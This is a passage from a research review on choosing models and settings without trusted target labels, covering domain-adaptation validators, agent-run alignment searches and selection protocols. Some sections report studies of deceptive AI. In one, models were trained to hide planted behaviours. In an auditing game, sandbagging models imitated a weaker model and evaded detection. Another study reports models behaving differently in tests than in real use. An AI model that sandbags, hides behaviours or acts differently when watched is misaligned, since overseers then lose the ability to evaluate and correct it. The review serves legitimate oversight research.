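| Trained with a method near the middle | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Trained with the winning method | 5.7 | 2.1 |

Almost all the improvement came from the lower half of the ranking. On deception, the winning method did no better than a middling one. The method near the bottom did worse than no training, even though its optimized score was positive. Chen and colleagues suggest that the benchmarks may have reached their limit, the small models may have little room left to improve, or gains may be continuing too slowly for four audits to detect. Luck probably also explains part of the winner's lead in the optimized ranking.

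In another experiment, Chen and colleagues ran agents that could train only methods a judge model considered novel. For sycophancy, the best novel method had a higher optimized score than the best method from the ordinary search but a worse Petri score, so choosing by optimized score would have picked the less safe method.

### The best of 150 attempts

Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers, covering seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. But the researchers couldn't revise their written proposals after seeing a score, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 scored methods. Chen and colleagues warn that this biases the agents' result upwards, and they don't treat the comparison as direct.

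A rough calculation suggests the bias could be about 9 percentage points. Suppose a failure has four benchmarks with 200 examples each, the untrained model scores 50% on all of them, and 150 equally good methods score 70%. Each method truly closes 40% of the gap to a perfect score. If the errors are independent, the standard error of each method's measured gap closure is about 3.2 points, and the best of the 150 will appear to close about 49%. The real bias is probably smaller, because the methods differed in quality.

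On deception, Anthropic reports that the agents' best method did 20% better than the best human idea. Some of that lead could be luck, because the method was picked as the best of the agents' attempts. Repeating the search gave similar results, with 82% of the gap closed in the main run and 85% on average over several runs. The main result is therefore unlikely to be a fluke, but each run's figure is also for its best method, so the same kind of luck could have raised all of them.

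The best human idea for deception included a rule for choosing checkpoints. The rule keeps the checkpoint that least often contradicts facts the model has shown it knows, using test prompts that the method generates itself. It also checks that the model hasn't become vague or started to "correct" true statements. The rule requires answers to ordinary science questions but no benchmark scores. The agents' best method for deception uses fixed settings that the agents chose while receiving benchmark scores. A team applying that method to a failure without benchmarks would have no scores to guide adjustments.

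### Where the second design is weaker

The agents' search also favoured methods that nearly failed the checks on side effects. Chen and colleagues rejected a method only if it clearly reduced a model's scores in general knowledge, mathematics or following instructions. With their sample sizes, the check could reliably detect only drops of more than about 11 to 13 points. For all ten failures, the winning method reduced the instruction-following score, in five cases by 9.5 to 12 points. Chen and colleagues state that the check can rule out a collapse but can't show that capabilities are unchanged.

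In further experiments, agents worked on ten failures at once in much larger models and optimized the Petri score directly, so the audit was no longer a held-out test. On a model with 32 billion parameters, the best accepted method scored 21.6 and the best rejected method scored 48.0. The rejected method had made the model refuse too many harmless requests, and the accepted one barely passed the same check. The accepted method's estimated refusal rating was slightly worse than the original model's, but the difference could be noise.

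In the most striking result, Claude Sonnet 5 worked for 60 hours on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a stronger model that hadn't yet had most of its alignment training. It tried more than 50 solutions, and the best closed 65% of the gap on Petri, compared with 72% for the released model. The agent could change only the training data and had to avoid making any of the ten failures significantly worse, which ruled out some easy ways of raising the score. But Petri scores guided the search here too, so the result isn't evidence of how the model would do on an audit the agent hadn't optimized for. A second audit not used in the search would be a better test.

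### What a superhuman task would lack

Both studies depend on reliable evaluations. Wen and colleagues needed the true label of every test example to calculate PGR. Chen and colleagues needed reliably scored benchmarks and a judge able to recognize bad behaviour. Their judge in the main audits, Claude Sonnet 4.6, was far more capable than the models it assessed, which had 2 to 7 billion parameters. A judge assessing a superhuman model would be less capable than that model.

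Hiding the test set doesn't solve this problem. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026) discusses research tasks that have no clear success criteria and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. Researchers can't safely deploy a powerful model to see whether it does serious harm, so they have to rely on indirect measures. When developers train agents to produce work that reviewers approve of, the remaining mistakes tend to be the ones reviewers are least likely to notice.

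Selection has a similar effect when two evaluations share an error. Suppose the true quality of 150 methods varies with a standard deviation of 4 points. Each evaluation adds an error of its own with a standard deviation of 3 points, and both also share an error of the same size, perhaps because their judges prefer the same confident style. If everything is independent and normally distributed, the method that wins on the first evaluation will, on average:

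- score 15 points above the mean on the first evaluation
- score 11 points above the mean on a hidden second evaluation
- be only 7 points better than the mean in reality.

The hidden evaluation removes the error specific to the scored test set, but not the error the two share. A team that saw 11 points on an untouched test could not tell from that result that 4 of them were false.

Claude models proposed the methods, checked the code and judged the audits in these studies, so the same errors could plausibly occur at each stage. Bowkis and colleagues warn that AI systems with common weights, data or training may make more correlated mistakes than human researchers do. Some of Chen and colleagues' benchmarks reduce this risk by using fixed scoring rules, but such rules can only be used when someone knows what a correct response looks like.

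The evaluations also rely on the researchers' definition of the problem. Chen and colleagues chose hidden benchmarks and audit scenarios that test the same mechanism as the optimized benchmarks. For deception, they distinguish lying under pressure from lying on instruction, and test only whether a fix for lying under pressure works in new settings. This fairly tests whether a method fixes a known failure, but it can't reveal a failure that nobody has described yet. Chen and colleagues point out that without a benchmark for such a failure, their agents would have nothing to optimize.

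## Which selection rules work without target labels?

Li and Cai's example showed that two target domains can have the same inputs but different correct answers. A rule that uses only source labels and unlabelled target inputs will pick the same model for both domains, even if a different model is best for each.

Suppose a grader can see only whether a program passes an automatic check. Half of the short programs are correct, and the check passes 80% of the correct ones and 20% of the incorrect ones. The long programs have no labels, and 74% of them pass. One explanation is that, as with the short programs, 80% of those that pass are correct, as are 20% of those that fail. Another is that the check still passes 80% of correct programs and 20% of incorrect ones, but more than half of the long programs are correct.

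| What stayed the same | Share of long programs that are correct | Accuracy of a grader that follows the check | Accuracy of a grader that approves everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| The meaning of a pass | 64.4% | 80% | 64.4% |
| The check's error rates | 90% | 80% | 90% |

The team has the same data in both cases. A rule that picks the first grader loses 10 points if the second explanation is true, and a rule that picks the second grader loses 15.6 points if the first explanation is true.

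Researchers call the first case *covariate shift* and the second *label shift*. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) uses a similar example to show that no single method can estimate accuracy correctly under both. It also proves, more generally, that if a classifier could be any function, its target accuracy can be worked out only when the assumptions about the shift determine how likely each label is for every target input, so estimating accuracy is as hard as finding the best possible classifier.

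Even strong assumptions may not be enough in practice. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) presents a theorem by Ben-David and Urner about an unusually favourable case, in which the source covers the target well and a single target label would identify the right classifier. Without that label, to keep its error below ε with probability 1 − δ, a learner needs at least √((1 − 2(ε + δ)) × |X|) examples, where |X| is the number of possible inputs. With ε and δ both at 0.1 and a trillion possible inputs, that is about 775,000 examples.

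### Importance-weighted validation

If the team is willing to assume covariate shift, it can reweight its labelled source examples so that they resemble the target:

estimated target error = average over source examples of w(x) × 1[f(x) ≠ y], where w(x) = p_target(x) / p_source(x).

The term 1[f(x) ≠ y] is 1 when the model is wrong and 0 when it is right. Suppose 20% of the short source programs use several modules, compared with 80% of the long target programs. Each short program with several modules then gets a weight of 0.8/0.2 = 4, and each short program with a single module gets 0.2/0.8 = 0.25. Grader A is right on 97% of single-module programs and 60% of multi-module programs, while grader B is right on 90% and 80%. A scores higher on plain source validation (89.6% to 88.0%), but B scores higher on the weighted estimate (82.0% to 67.4%).

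The method fails if the target contains inputs that never occur in the source, because there is nothing to reweight. Inputs that are rare in the source are also a problem. If 0.1% of the short programs represent half of the long ones, each gets a weight of 500, and in a validation set of 2,000 short programs, two programs determine half of the estimate.

The team must also estimate the weights. Deep embedded validation (DEV) trains a classifier to tell source inputs from target inputs and calculates the weights from its probabilities. It then applies a correction meant to reduce noise. Musgrave, Belongie and Lim (2022) point out in *Three New Validators and a Large-Scale Benchmark Ranking for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* that this correction can become extremely large when the weights hardly vary. *Consensus-Driven Active Model Selection* (2025) compares selection rules on shifts from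 photographs to sketches, clip art and paintings. DEV's choices fell 4.6, 49.3 and 34.7 points short of the best model, while plain source validation's fell 0.5, 4.5 and 1.3 points short.

### Average thresholded confidence

Garg and colleagues estimate a model's accuracy on unlabeled data from its confidence, which can be its highest class probability. Suppose a grader gets 80% of held-out short programs right. The team sets a threshold, say 0.72, so that 20% of those programs have a confidence below it. The programs below the threshold need not be the ones the grader gets wrong, as long as the two shares match. If 35% of the long programs then fall below 0.72, the estimated accuracy on long programs is 65%. To choose a model, the team would repeat this for all 20 graders, each with its own threshold, and keep the grader with the highest estimate.

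The method assumes that the share of low-confidence cases grows in step with the share of errors. On new versions of the ImageNet photographs, its accuracy estimates were off by 0.8 points on average, compared with about 6 points for estimates based on the model's average confidence or on the disagreement between two models. The method did much worse when the target images showed unfamiliar subtypes of the known classes, with an average error of 18.3 points on one such dataset.

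Garg and colleagues' threshold method fails when a model is confidently wrong. If a grader has learned to treat tidy comments as a sign of correct code, and the long programs all have tidy comments, few of them will fall below the confidence threshold, however many are faulty. Garg and colleagues prove that the method works in a simple theoretical setting where only the strength of a spurious correlation changes. In the same setting, it overestimates accuracy if the feature that determines the label covers a narrower range in the target domain.

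The method's tests measured how well it estimates one model's accuracy on many datasets, which is different from ranking many models on one dataset. Errors that affect every candidate equally wouldn't change the ranking. But if errors of 18 points varied from one grader to another, they could easily hide the 9-point difference between configurations 7 and 12.

### Agreement between independently trained models

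On many shifts, models' source and target accuracies fall close to a straight line after both are transformed by Φ⁻¹, the inverse of the standard normal cumulative distribution function. Fitting this line requires target labels, but Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022) showed in *Agreement-on-the-Line* how to estimate it without them. They measured how often two neural networks give the same answer on source inputs and on target inputs. When the accuracies fell on a line, the agreement rates of pairs of networks fell on nearly the same line.

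| Shift | Slope for accuracy | R² for accuracy | Slope for agreement | R² for agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 images with added fog | 0.834 | 0.995 | 0.870 | 0.996 |
| Satellite images (fMoW) | 0.952 | 0.998 | 0.954 | 0.995 |
| Wildlife cameras (iWildCam) | 0.700 | 0.738 | 0.411 | 0.424 |
| Tumour tissue (Camelyon17) | 0.373 | 0.263 | 0.381 | 0.226 |

The agreement line for fog has a slope of 0.870 and an intercept of −0.239. For a network that gets 90% of ordinary CIFAR-10 images right, Φ⁻¹(0.90) is 1.28, so the predicted accuracy on foggy images is Φ(0.870 × 1.28 − 0.239), or about 81%. The line fitted with true labels gives 80%.

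When the line slopes upward, the model with the highest source accuracy always has the highest predicted target accuracy, so the method selects the same model as source validation. It is useful in practice for checking whether source validation can be trusted. On Camelyon17, agreement fits a line poorly, which correctly indicates that source accuracy is a poor basis for choosing a model there but doesn't identify a better one.

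The check relies on an empirical regularity and can fail when graders share errors. If all 20 graders overlook incompatible assumptions in distant modules, they will agree about the programs that contain them. Changing the true labels would change every grader's accuracy but not the agreement rates.

Agreement can also pick a model directly, by keeping the candidate whose predictions best match the average of all the candidates' predictions. *Consensus-Driven Active Model Selection* compares this rule with source validation on three shifts. The rule's choices were within 0.4, 2.8 and 0.2 points of the best model, closer than source validation on every shift. The rule fails when most of the candidates make the same mistake.

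### Stability under harmless changes and across seeds

A team could prefer the grader whose verdicts change least under edits that shouldn't affect them, such as renaming the variables in a program. This rule can favor a bad grader, because one that approves every program is perfectly consistent.

*Safe Domain Adaptation for Physics* (Kharuk, 2026) reports this failure in a simulated experiment. A small network estimates the energy of particle showers from nine detector stations. It trains on labelled simulations and adapts to unlabelled "experimental" data that differs from them. The main setting to choose is the adaptation strength. Kharuk compared four label-free signals with how accurately the network recovered the true energy distribution. The table gives Spearman rank correlations, where 1 means the signal ranks the settings perfectly and a negative value means it tends to rank them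 backwards.

| Signal | Preferred models | Rank correlation with true recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Separability | Source and target are hard to tell apart inside the network | 0.3 |
| Conditional discrepancy | Internal features match among events with similar predicted energy | 0.77 |
| Consistency | Predictions change little under harmless edits to the input | −0.4 to −0.7 |
| Spread across seeds | Runs with different starting weights predict similar distributions | 1.00 |

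Consistency ranked the settings backwards because a network that predicts only a narrow, wrong range of energies gives the same wrong answers after any harmless edit to its input. Kharuk also rejected conditional discrepancy, despite its high correlation, because the unadapted network, which was excluded from the correlations, had the best score on it and the worst recovery.

Comparing seeds catches some failures that a single run can't, because unstable training makes the results vary. But runs can also agree because they share a bias. With almost no adaptation, every seed gives nearly the same wrong distribution, so the spread is close to zero. As adaptation gets stronger, the spread rises to a peak, falls to a minimum and then rises again. Kharuk's rule first discards settings for which more than 30% of seeds have over three times the unadapted network's error on labelled source data.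 It then picks the setting at the minimum after the first peak.

In every case studied, the rule chose a setting whose error in the recovered distribution was within 25% of the lowest available. However, the correlation of 1.00 comes from one simulated case, and Kharuk could see the true results while developing the rule. Unlike Zaveri, Kharuk doesn't report freezing the rule and testing it on new data. The rule would also fail to detect a bias that persists at every strength of adaptation and in every seed.

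### Tuning on automatically inferred groups

JTT lost 24 to 41 points of worst-group accuracy when Liu and colleagues tuned it without group labels. *Trained Models Tell Us How to Make Them Robust to Spurious Correlation* (Ghaznavi, Asadollahzadeh and colleagues, 2024) introduces EVaLS, a method meant to avoid this loss by inferring groups from the model's behaviour. EVaLS starts with an ERM model and splits the labelled validation data in two.

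EVaLS splits its data in half. From one half, it takes the k examples with the highest loss and the k with the lowest loss in each class, and retrains the model's last layer on them. High-loss examples tend to come from minority groups and low-loss examples from majority groups, so the selected set is more balanced than the original data. EVaLS uses the other half to choose k and the remaining settings. An existing algorithm, EIIL, uses the ERM model's predictions to divide this half into two "environments" in which the predictions relate to the labels as differently as possible. EVaLS then divides each environment by class and keeps the settings with the highest accuracy on the worst-performing group.

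The table gives worst-group accuracy in percent, measured with the true groups.

| Dataset | ERM | EVaLS, tuned on true groups | EVaLS, tuned on inferred groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 66.4 | 89.4 | 88.4 |
| CelebA | 47.4 | 84.6 | 85.3 |
| UrbanCars | 18.7 | 83.5 | 82.1 |

Tuning on inferred groups lowered performance by at most 1.4 points. The CelebA result is more informative than the Waterbirds result, because the Waterbirds validation set is balanced in a way that already provides some information about the groups.

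EVaLS assumes that the ERM model relies on the spurious feature, because otherwise its predictions contain no information about the groups. On datasets with spurious correlations, the share of minority examples differed between the two environments of a class by an average of 28.7 percentage points. The difference was only 0.8 points for the rarer class of CivilComments, a set of online comments, and 1.1 and 1.9 points for two classes of MultiNLI. Ghaznavi and colleagues therefore consider both datasets outside the method's scope.

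EVaLS also needs correct class labels for its validation data, which must include the minority groups. A team with labels only for short programs could use it to find a neglected kind of short program, but not to find failures that occur only in long programs.

### How large is the remaining oracle gap?

Musgrave and colleagues compared 35 variants of eight kinds of rule, using a million checkpoints from ten domain adaptation algorithms. For each algorithm, they found the rule whose scores best matched the true ranking of checkpoints on average. They then measured how much less accurate the five training runs it ranked highest were than the oracle's top five.

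| Adaptation algorithm | Best rule | Points lost relative to the oracle |
|---|---|---|
| ATDOC | BNM | 1.7 |
| MCC | ClassAMI | 2.3 |
| MMD | Source accuracy | 5.0 |
| DANN | Source accuracy | 5.4 |
| GVB | Source accuracy | 6.3 |

BNM favours models whose predictions are confident and spread over many classes. ClassAMI clusters the model's internal features and measures how well the clusters match the predicted classes. A team without target labels might lose more accuracy than the table shows, because Musgrave and colleagues needed those labels to find the best rule for each algorithm.

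Source accuracy was the best rule for six of the ten algorithms, but it often selected a model that had barely changed. Every run started from a model already trained on the source, and that starting model often had the highest source accuracy. In one task, models trained on plain handwritten digits must read digits on coloured backgrounds. The starting model got 57.6% right. DANN reached 92.2% when target labels were used to select the model (oracle selection), but only 57.6% when source accuracy was used.

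*How Far from Clinical Deployment?* (Xiong, Gallée and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 rules on more than 80,000 models for brain scans, chest X-rays and eye images. Across 11 shifts, the best rule for each shift fell short of the oracle by 6.4 points on average, and again only target labels could show which rule was best. Luck accounts for some of the gap, because the oracle picked and scored models on the same images, and each set of brain scans had only about a hundred. Luck is unlikely to explain most of the largest gap, 10.6 points, which occurred when models trained on one collection of chest X-rays were tested on diagnosing pneumonia in children.

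Xiong and colleagues also found that the same rule could be useful in one case and harmful in another. On a shift between two types of eye image, BNM's scores had a rank correlation of 0.88 with true accuracy for checkpoints from one algorithm and −0.42 for those from another. ClassAMI's correlation for a single algorithm was 0.53 on one shift and −0.51 on another. Comparing algorithms was even harder. On one pair of brain-scan datasets, the loss on source data had a correlation of 0.57 within one algorithm, but −0.04 among the top-scoring checkpoints of all the algorithms.

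Selection can be difficult even without a distribution shift. In *AgentSSL* (Lin, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026), AI agents wrote training programs for image classification tasks with few labels and many unlabelled images. When the agents used a label-free score to guide their search, picking the highest-scoring program lost between 1.9 and 24.1 points relative to the best program they had written, with an average loss of 10.6 over 12 settings. A small labelled validation set wasn't always better, and in one setting it led to a loss of 47.3 points.

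Some label-free scores use only a model's internal features. Lin and colleagues note that such scores can't distinguish two programs that use the same fixed features differently. They also warn that the oracle gap can grow as agents write more programs. This fits the formula for the expected oracle gap, (1 − r)σm_k, since m_k rises with the number of candidates.

### Averaging instead of choosing

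A team can combine several models instead of picking one. If three graders are each right 80% of the time and make independent errors, a majority vote is right 89.6% of the time. A combination can therefore beat the oracle's choice, which is the best single candidate. The vote stays at 80% if the graders always make the same errors.

Xiong and colleagues averaged the predictions of the models that the 13 rules selected for each algorithm. This gave a mean accuracy of 78.0%, against 78.2% for the best single rule, and doesn't require knowing which rule is best. Averaging beat the best rule on eight of the 11 shifts. On one chest X-ray shift, however, the average included enough bad models to reduce accuracy to 55.1%, compared with 74.9% for the best rule. Without that shift, averaging would have led by 1.8 points.

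Another option is to combine all the models in a search, giving better ones more influence. *Parameter Choice and Neuro-Symbolic Approaches for Deep Domain-Invariant Learning* (2024) tests an importance-weighted combination with 11 adaptation algorithms on text, images and time series. In one of its examples, the combination does better than any single model in the search. The weights depend on assumptions about how the source and target domains are related.

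Averaging the weights of several candidate models produces a single model that takes no more compute to run than any one of them, whereas averaging their predictions requires running every model on every input. SWAD averages the weights from many steps of one training run, and "model soups" average the weights of several fine-tuned copies of the same pretrained model. The copies need a common starting point because networks trained from different starting points can store the same information in different weights, and averaging those weights would destroy it.

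Weight averaging still requires some choices. SWAD uses source validation loss to decide which part of the run to average, and one version of model soups adds a copy only if accuracy on held-out data improves. A plain average of all copies avoids choosing among them but includes the bad ones. Averaging weights also doesn't remove errors that all the copies share, and it brought no consistent benefit in Burns and colleagues' weak-to-strong experiments.

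### Tests on language models

Garg and colleagues tested thresholded confidence on DistilBERT, a small language model. The method's accuracy estimates were off by 1.6 points on Amazon reviews and 7.1 points on CivilComments, while estimates based on the disagreement between two models were off by about 17 points on both.

Agreement-on-the-line is less dependable for fine-tuned language models than for networks trained from scratch. *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) describes 450 fine-tuning runs of GPT-2 and OPT models that varied the starting weights of the final layer, the order of the training data, or which examples the model saw. Only random starting weights reliably produced matching lines. On questions about Amazon reviews, the predicted scores were off by an average of 6.3% with random final layers, 10.3% with shuffled data and 16.2%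 with different subsets of the data.

Fine-tuned copies of one model have nearly the same weights, so they tend to make the same errors on unfamiliar inputs. They then agree almost as often on the target as on the source, so the method predicts almost no loss of accuracy. If the 20 graders differ only in the order of their training data, their agreement could make source validation look much safer than it is.

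Chang, Zhang and Wu (2026), in *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning*, used agreement to choose checkpoints of Qwen, Llama and Mistral models trained on mathematics. They found the most common answer to each question among all the checkpoints of a run, then kept the checkpoint that matched these answers most often. They compared this method with choosing by accuracy on about 300 labelled validation questions. The table shows average gains in test accuracy over 60 runs, with 95% confidence intervals.

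| Selection rule | Gain over the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss | Gain over the last checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on labelled questions | 0.71 points (0.25 to 1.22) | 0.01 points (−0.33 to 0.35) |
| Agreement among checkpoints | 0.85 points (0.36 to 1.40) | 0.15 points (−0.08 to 0.37) |

Choosing checkpoints by agreement worked about as well as choosing them with labels, but neither rule clearly beat keeping the last checkpoint. Chang and colleagues found similar results in 12 new runs on commonsense questions, using a procedure they had fixed in advance. In both experiments, the validation questions were similar to the test questions, and the models trained on ordinary labels rather than a weak supervisor's. If most of a student's checkpoints have learned a weak supervisor's errors, the most common answer to the affected questions will be wrong, and agreement will favour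 the checkpoints that give it.

*Uncertainty-Guided Checkpoint Selection for Reinforcement Finetuning of Large Language Models* (2025) proposes a rule that needs no validation set. It finds the training examples on which the model is most uncertain and picks the checkpoint with the highest reward on them. In the paper's experiments, this matched or beat selection on validation data. The rule depends on an accurate training reward, so it can't be relied on to detect over-optimization of a proxy reward.

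## How should models be chosen on tasks where no one can supply trusted labels?

A team without trusted labels for its target domain can choose settings on *stand-in tasks*, which resemble the target but have trusted labels. These tasks can be too hard for the model's overseer to judge, since labels can sometimes come from a machine, a specialist or a later event.

### Trusted labels beyond unaided human judgement

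A proof assistant such as Lean checks every logical step of a proof written in its formal language. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* describes how Claude agents wrote 13 million lines of Lean in 11 days to produce the first complete computer-checked proof of the theorem. Nobody could check that much text by hand. Reviewers took two months to find a gap in the much shorter proof that Andrew Wiles presented in 1993.

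People still have to check that the formal statement means what they intended. Anthropic used a program to confirm that Claude had proved the theorem as stated in Lean's main library. The checker can also have bugs. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a text operation for which Lean's logical definition gave one result and its compiled code gave another. This contradiction could be used to "prove" anything, including Fermat's Last Theorem. The bug was outside the kernel, the core program that checks proofs, and affected only proofs that trust compiled code. Listing a proof's axioms shows whether it relies on compiled code.

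A team that tunes its grader on machine-checked proofs is assuming the settings that make it good at recognizing valid proofs will also make it good at questions that have no formal statement, such as whether a million-line program does what its user wanted.

Later events can also supply labels. Bowkis and colleagues suggest using research problems that people solved after a model's training data ends. For example, a model trained before November 2026 could predict whether Zaveri's frozen selection rule would reliably beat plain source validation on two new datasets, and the published results show that it didn't. A safety test is also a kind of forecast of how a model will behave in use. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) checked such forecasts for six models and found that all six did worse in the tests than in comparable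 real situations. These labels help only if settings that work on questions that resolve within months also work on questions that may never resolve, or that could resolve only through a disaster.

Researchers can also create trusted labels themselves by training a model to have a hidden flaw. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 copies of a Llama model to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a secret preference for Russia's geopolitical interests, and not to admit it. An AI investigator then questioned each model and made ten guesses about what it was hiding. Because the researchers knew which behaviour each model had, they could measure which tools helped the investigator. A team using such models to choose audit tools has to assume that natural flaws are as easy to detect as planted ones. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that natural flaws may be harder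 to detect, because the narrow fine-tuning used to plant a flaw changes a small part of the model in ways that auditors can find.

In *sandwiching*, non-experts supervise a model that is more capable than they are but less capable than experts, who supply the labels and judge the result. Anthropic's *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022) reports that people who answered difficult questions with help from an unreliable chatbot did substantially better than either they or the chatbot did alone. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) uses the same design for software, with users who lack the expertise to specify or check what they want.

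Expert answers can also reveal that a promising method doesn't help. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports two studies in which people who judged a model's answers with extra assistance did no better overall than people who simply consulted the model. Sandwiching results carry over to superhuman models only if the experts supervising those models make errors similar to those that non-experts make today.

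Complementary labels, which only rule out a wrong answer, can also give an unbiased estimate of a model's accuracy, as *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* shows. Suppose each question has four options, and an expert rules out one of the three wrong ones at random. A model's wrong answer then matches the ruled-out option a third of the time. If the model picks the ruled-out option on 8% of questions, it is wrong on about 24% and right on about 76%. With 1,000 questions, the standard error of this estimate is about 2.6 percentage points, compared with 1.4 for ordinary labels.

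### A protocol for choosing settings

A team with several stand-in tasks could choose its settings as follows.

1. Write down the selection rule as part of the method, as Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz recommended, including the data it uses and how it breaks ties.
2. Give every method, including the baselines, the same number of trials.
3. Leave out one stand-in task at a time. Apply the rule to the other tasks, then score its choice on the task left out.
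4. Apply the rule to all the stand-in tasks and freeze the setting it picks, along with the prompts, thresholds and stopping point.
5. Score the frozen setting once on a sealed task, which nobody has used to develop the method or the rule.
6. Report the scores of the default setting, the rule's choice and the oracle's choice, and how much each varies between tasks.

The default is the setting the team would have used without a search, such as the one that comes with the published code. The search was worth doing only if the rule's choice beats this default.

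The protocol needs several stand-in tasks because a choice based on one may not carry over. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) constructs scores to predict how language models rank on six benchmarks. When the researchers chose a score using three benchmarks and half of the models, its rank correlation with performance on the other three benchmarks was 0.74. For another kind of score chosen on only one benchmark, the correlation was between 0.36 and 0.70, depending on how many models they used.

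Each setting also needs several random seeds. Zaveri tested the frozen rule on 14 target domains with five seeds each. On 11 of them, whether the rule beat plain source validation depended on the seed. On average, the rule gained 0.1 points (95% interval −0.7 to 1.0), and it won on five domains and lost on nine. Zaveri kept plain source validation. This is the closest real test of the protocol, though it involved only image classifiers.

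### Three settings on four tasks

Suppose a team tries three settings, X, Y and Z, on four stand-in tasks. Its rule is to pick the setting with the highest average score on the visible tasks. The table shows what happens when the team leaves out each task in turn.

| Task left out | X | Y | Z | Rule's choice | Its score | Oracle's choice | Its score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70 | 66 | 60 | Y | 66 | X | 70 |
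| 2 | 72 | 67 | 62 | Y | 67 | X | 72 |
| 3 | 68 | 66 | 61 | Y | 66 | X | 68 |
| 4 | 50 | 64 | 69 | X | 50 | Z | 69 |
| Average | 65 | 65.75 | 63 | | 62.25 | | 69.75 |

When the team leaves out task 1, for instance, X averages 63.3 on the other three tasks, Y 65.7 and Z 64. The rule therefore picks Y, which scores 66 on task 1. When the team leaves out task 4, X averages 70 on the other three, Y 66.3 and Z 61, so the rule picks X, which scores 50 on task 4.

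The rule averages 62.25, which is 7.5 points below the oracle and 3.5 below using Y every time. It also does worse than using X or Z every time. Because X scores low on task 4, the rule rejects X on the other three tasks, where X is best, and picks it only on task 4. If Y was the default, the team should keep it. If the team noticed Y only after seeing this table, it chose Y using all four tasks and needs a fifth to test that choice.

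The averages don't show how much the results vary. Y's scores range from 64 to 67, while the rule's choices score from 50 to 67. Readers of a paper that reported only the oracle's 69.75 would not learn that a team could end up with 50.

A closer look at the results on the first three tasks wouldn't have helped. X wins on all three, and its lowest score (68) is higher than Y's highest (67). X's scores vary by only four points, so they don't look unstable either. To avoid choosing X for task 4, the team would have needed other information, such as how task 4 differs from the rest.

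Zaveri reports a similar pattern in a retrospective analysis that chose a selection rule on three image datasets and scored it on the fourth. Compared with plain source validation, the chosen rules gained 0.2 points on each of two datasets but lost 0.3 on another and 1.9 on the last. On average they lost 0.4 points, mostly because of the last dataset.

A larger failure occurred when researchers tried to detect *sandbagging*, in which a model hides abilities during a test. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), one team trained five models, some to sandbag, and a second team had to identify which ones. In a practice round with simple models, reading transcripts and trying different prompts mostly worked. In the final round, the second team relied mainly on the same methods and classified only one of the five models correctly. They were confident that only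 one model, called Cedar, was fit to deploy, but Cedar was sandbagging.

The first team deliberately made the final models harder to tell apart. It trained the sandbaggers to imitate a genuinely weaker model and gave some of the harmless models suspicious-looking habits. The practice round couldn't have shown how well the detection methods would work against either trick. When the detectives were allowed to train the models, they detected Cedar but still got only two of five right. One team of detectives and ten models across both rounds are too few to give a reliable failure rate.

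### Best average or best worst case?

The team could instead pick the setting whose lowest score is highest. In the example, this worst-case rule leads to the same four choices as the average rule, including X when task 4 is hidden. It can protect against a failure only if that failure shows up on one of the stand-in tasks.

Once the team has seen all four tasks, both rules pick Y, but the average rule does so only narrowly. If X had scored 54 on task 4 instead of 50, its average would have been 66, a quarter of a point above Y's. The worst-case rule would still have picked Y, because Y's lowest score is 64.

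The worst-case rule is more sensitive to noise than averaging, since one unlucky score can decide the choice. Suppose a setting's true accuracy is 66% on each of four tasks. Measured on 200 examples per task, each score has a standard error of 3.3 points, and the lowest of the four will be about 62.5% on average. The average of the four scores has a standard error of 1.7 points.

Zaveri tested a compromise that weights the average score over held-out source domains and the lowest score equally. Compared with plain source validation, it lowered target accuracy by 0.1 points on images, which could easily be noise, and by 0.3 points on product reviews, which was statistically significant. Another rule subtracted the standard deviation across domains from the average. On eight image tasks where Zaveri had scored every configuration, the configurations it chose fell 1.2 points short of the best.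 This improved on the plain average over held-out domains, which fell 2.1 points short, but the simplest rule, plain source validation, fell only 0.9 points short.

These experiments give little reason to expect a worst-case rule to raise average performance. A team might still prefer one if it can't undo the harm from a bad failure. Choosing Y over X loses about four points on the first three tasks and gains 14 on the fourth. That is worthwhile if tasks like the fourth are common enough or if failing on them does enough harm.

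### Ranking settings or only rejecting them

A team usually has unlabelled examples of the target task, so it can also use label-free signals such as agreement between models. It could pick the setting that scores best on such a signal, or use the signal only to reject settings that look broken and choose among the rest by their performance on the stand-in tasks.

Rejecting bad settings is easier than picking the best one, because broken settings usually differ more from good ones than good ones do from each other. *Discovery of Hidden Miscalibration Regimes* (2026) uses a proxy score to select settings for a method that finds inputs on which a model's confidence is wrong. It needs a proxy because in practice nobody knows how wrong the confidence is on each input. The proxy ranked settings reliably when their true quality differed a lot, but less reliably when they were close. Choosing the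 wrong setting does little harm when the alternatives are close in quality.

Zaveri's results on the eight image tasks show that a score can rank a whole pool of configurations well and still be a poor way to choose the best one. The average over held-out domains had a rank correlation of 0.82 with target accuracy, and the version that subtracts the standard deviation had 0.75. Yet the configurations chosen by the plain average fell further short of the best one. These scores used source labels, but label-free scores can fail in the same way. Using a score only to reject poor configurations is easier, because it just has to rank them at the bottom.

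Suppose the team in the example plans to use X, but will switch to Y if a check on unlabelled examples of task 4 rejects X. The check might reject X because it approves 97% of the programs there, though it approved about half of them on the other tasks. If X has failed, switching to Y gains 14 points. If the programs are just better on task 4 and X works as usual, switching loses about 3.7 points. Switching is worthwhile on average if X has failed in more than about 21% of such rejections.

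The team should set the rejection threshold before it sees the target. It can't learn from the first three tasks how often the check detects failures, because X, Y and Z don't fail on any of them. It could deliberately train with some bad settings, such as far too many steps, and see whether the check rejects them.

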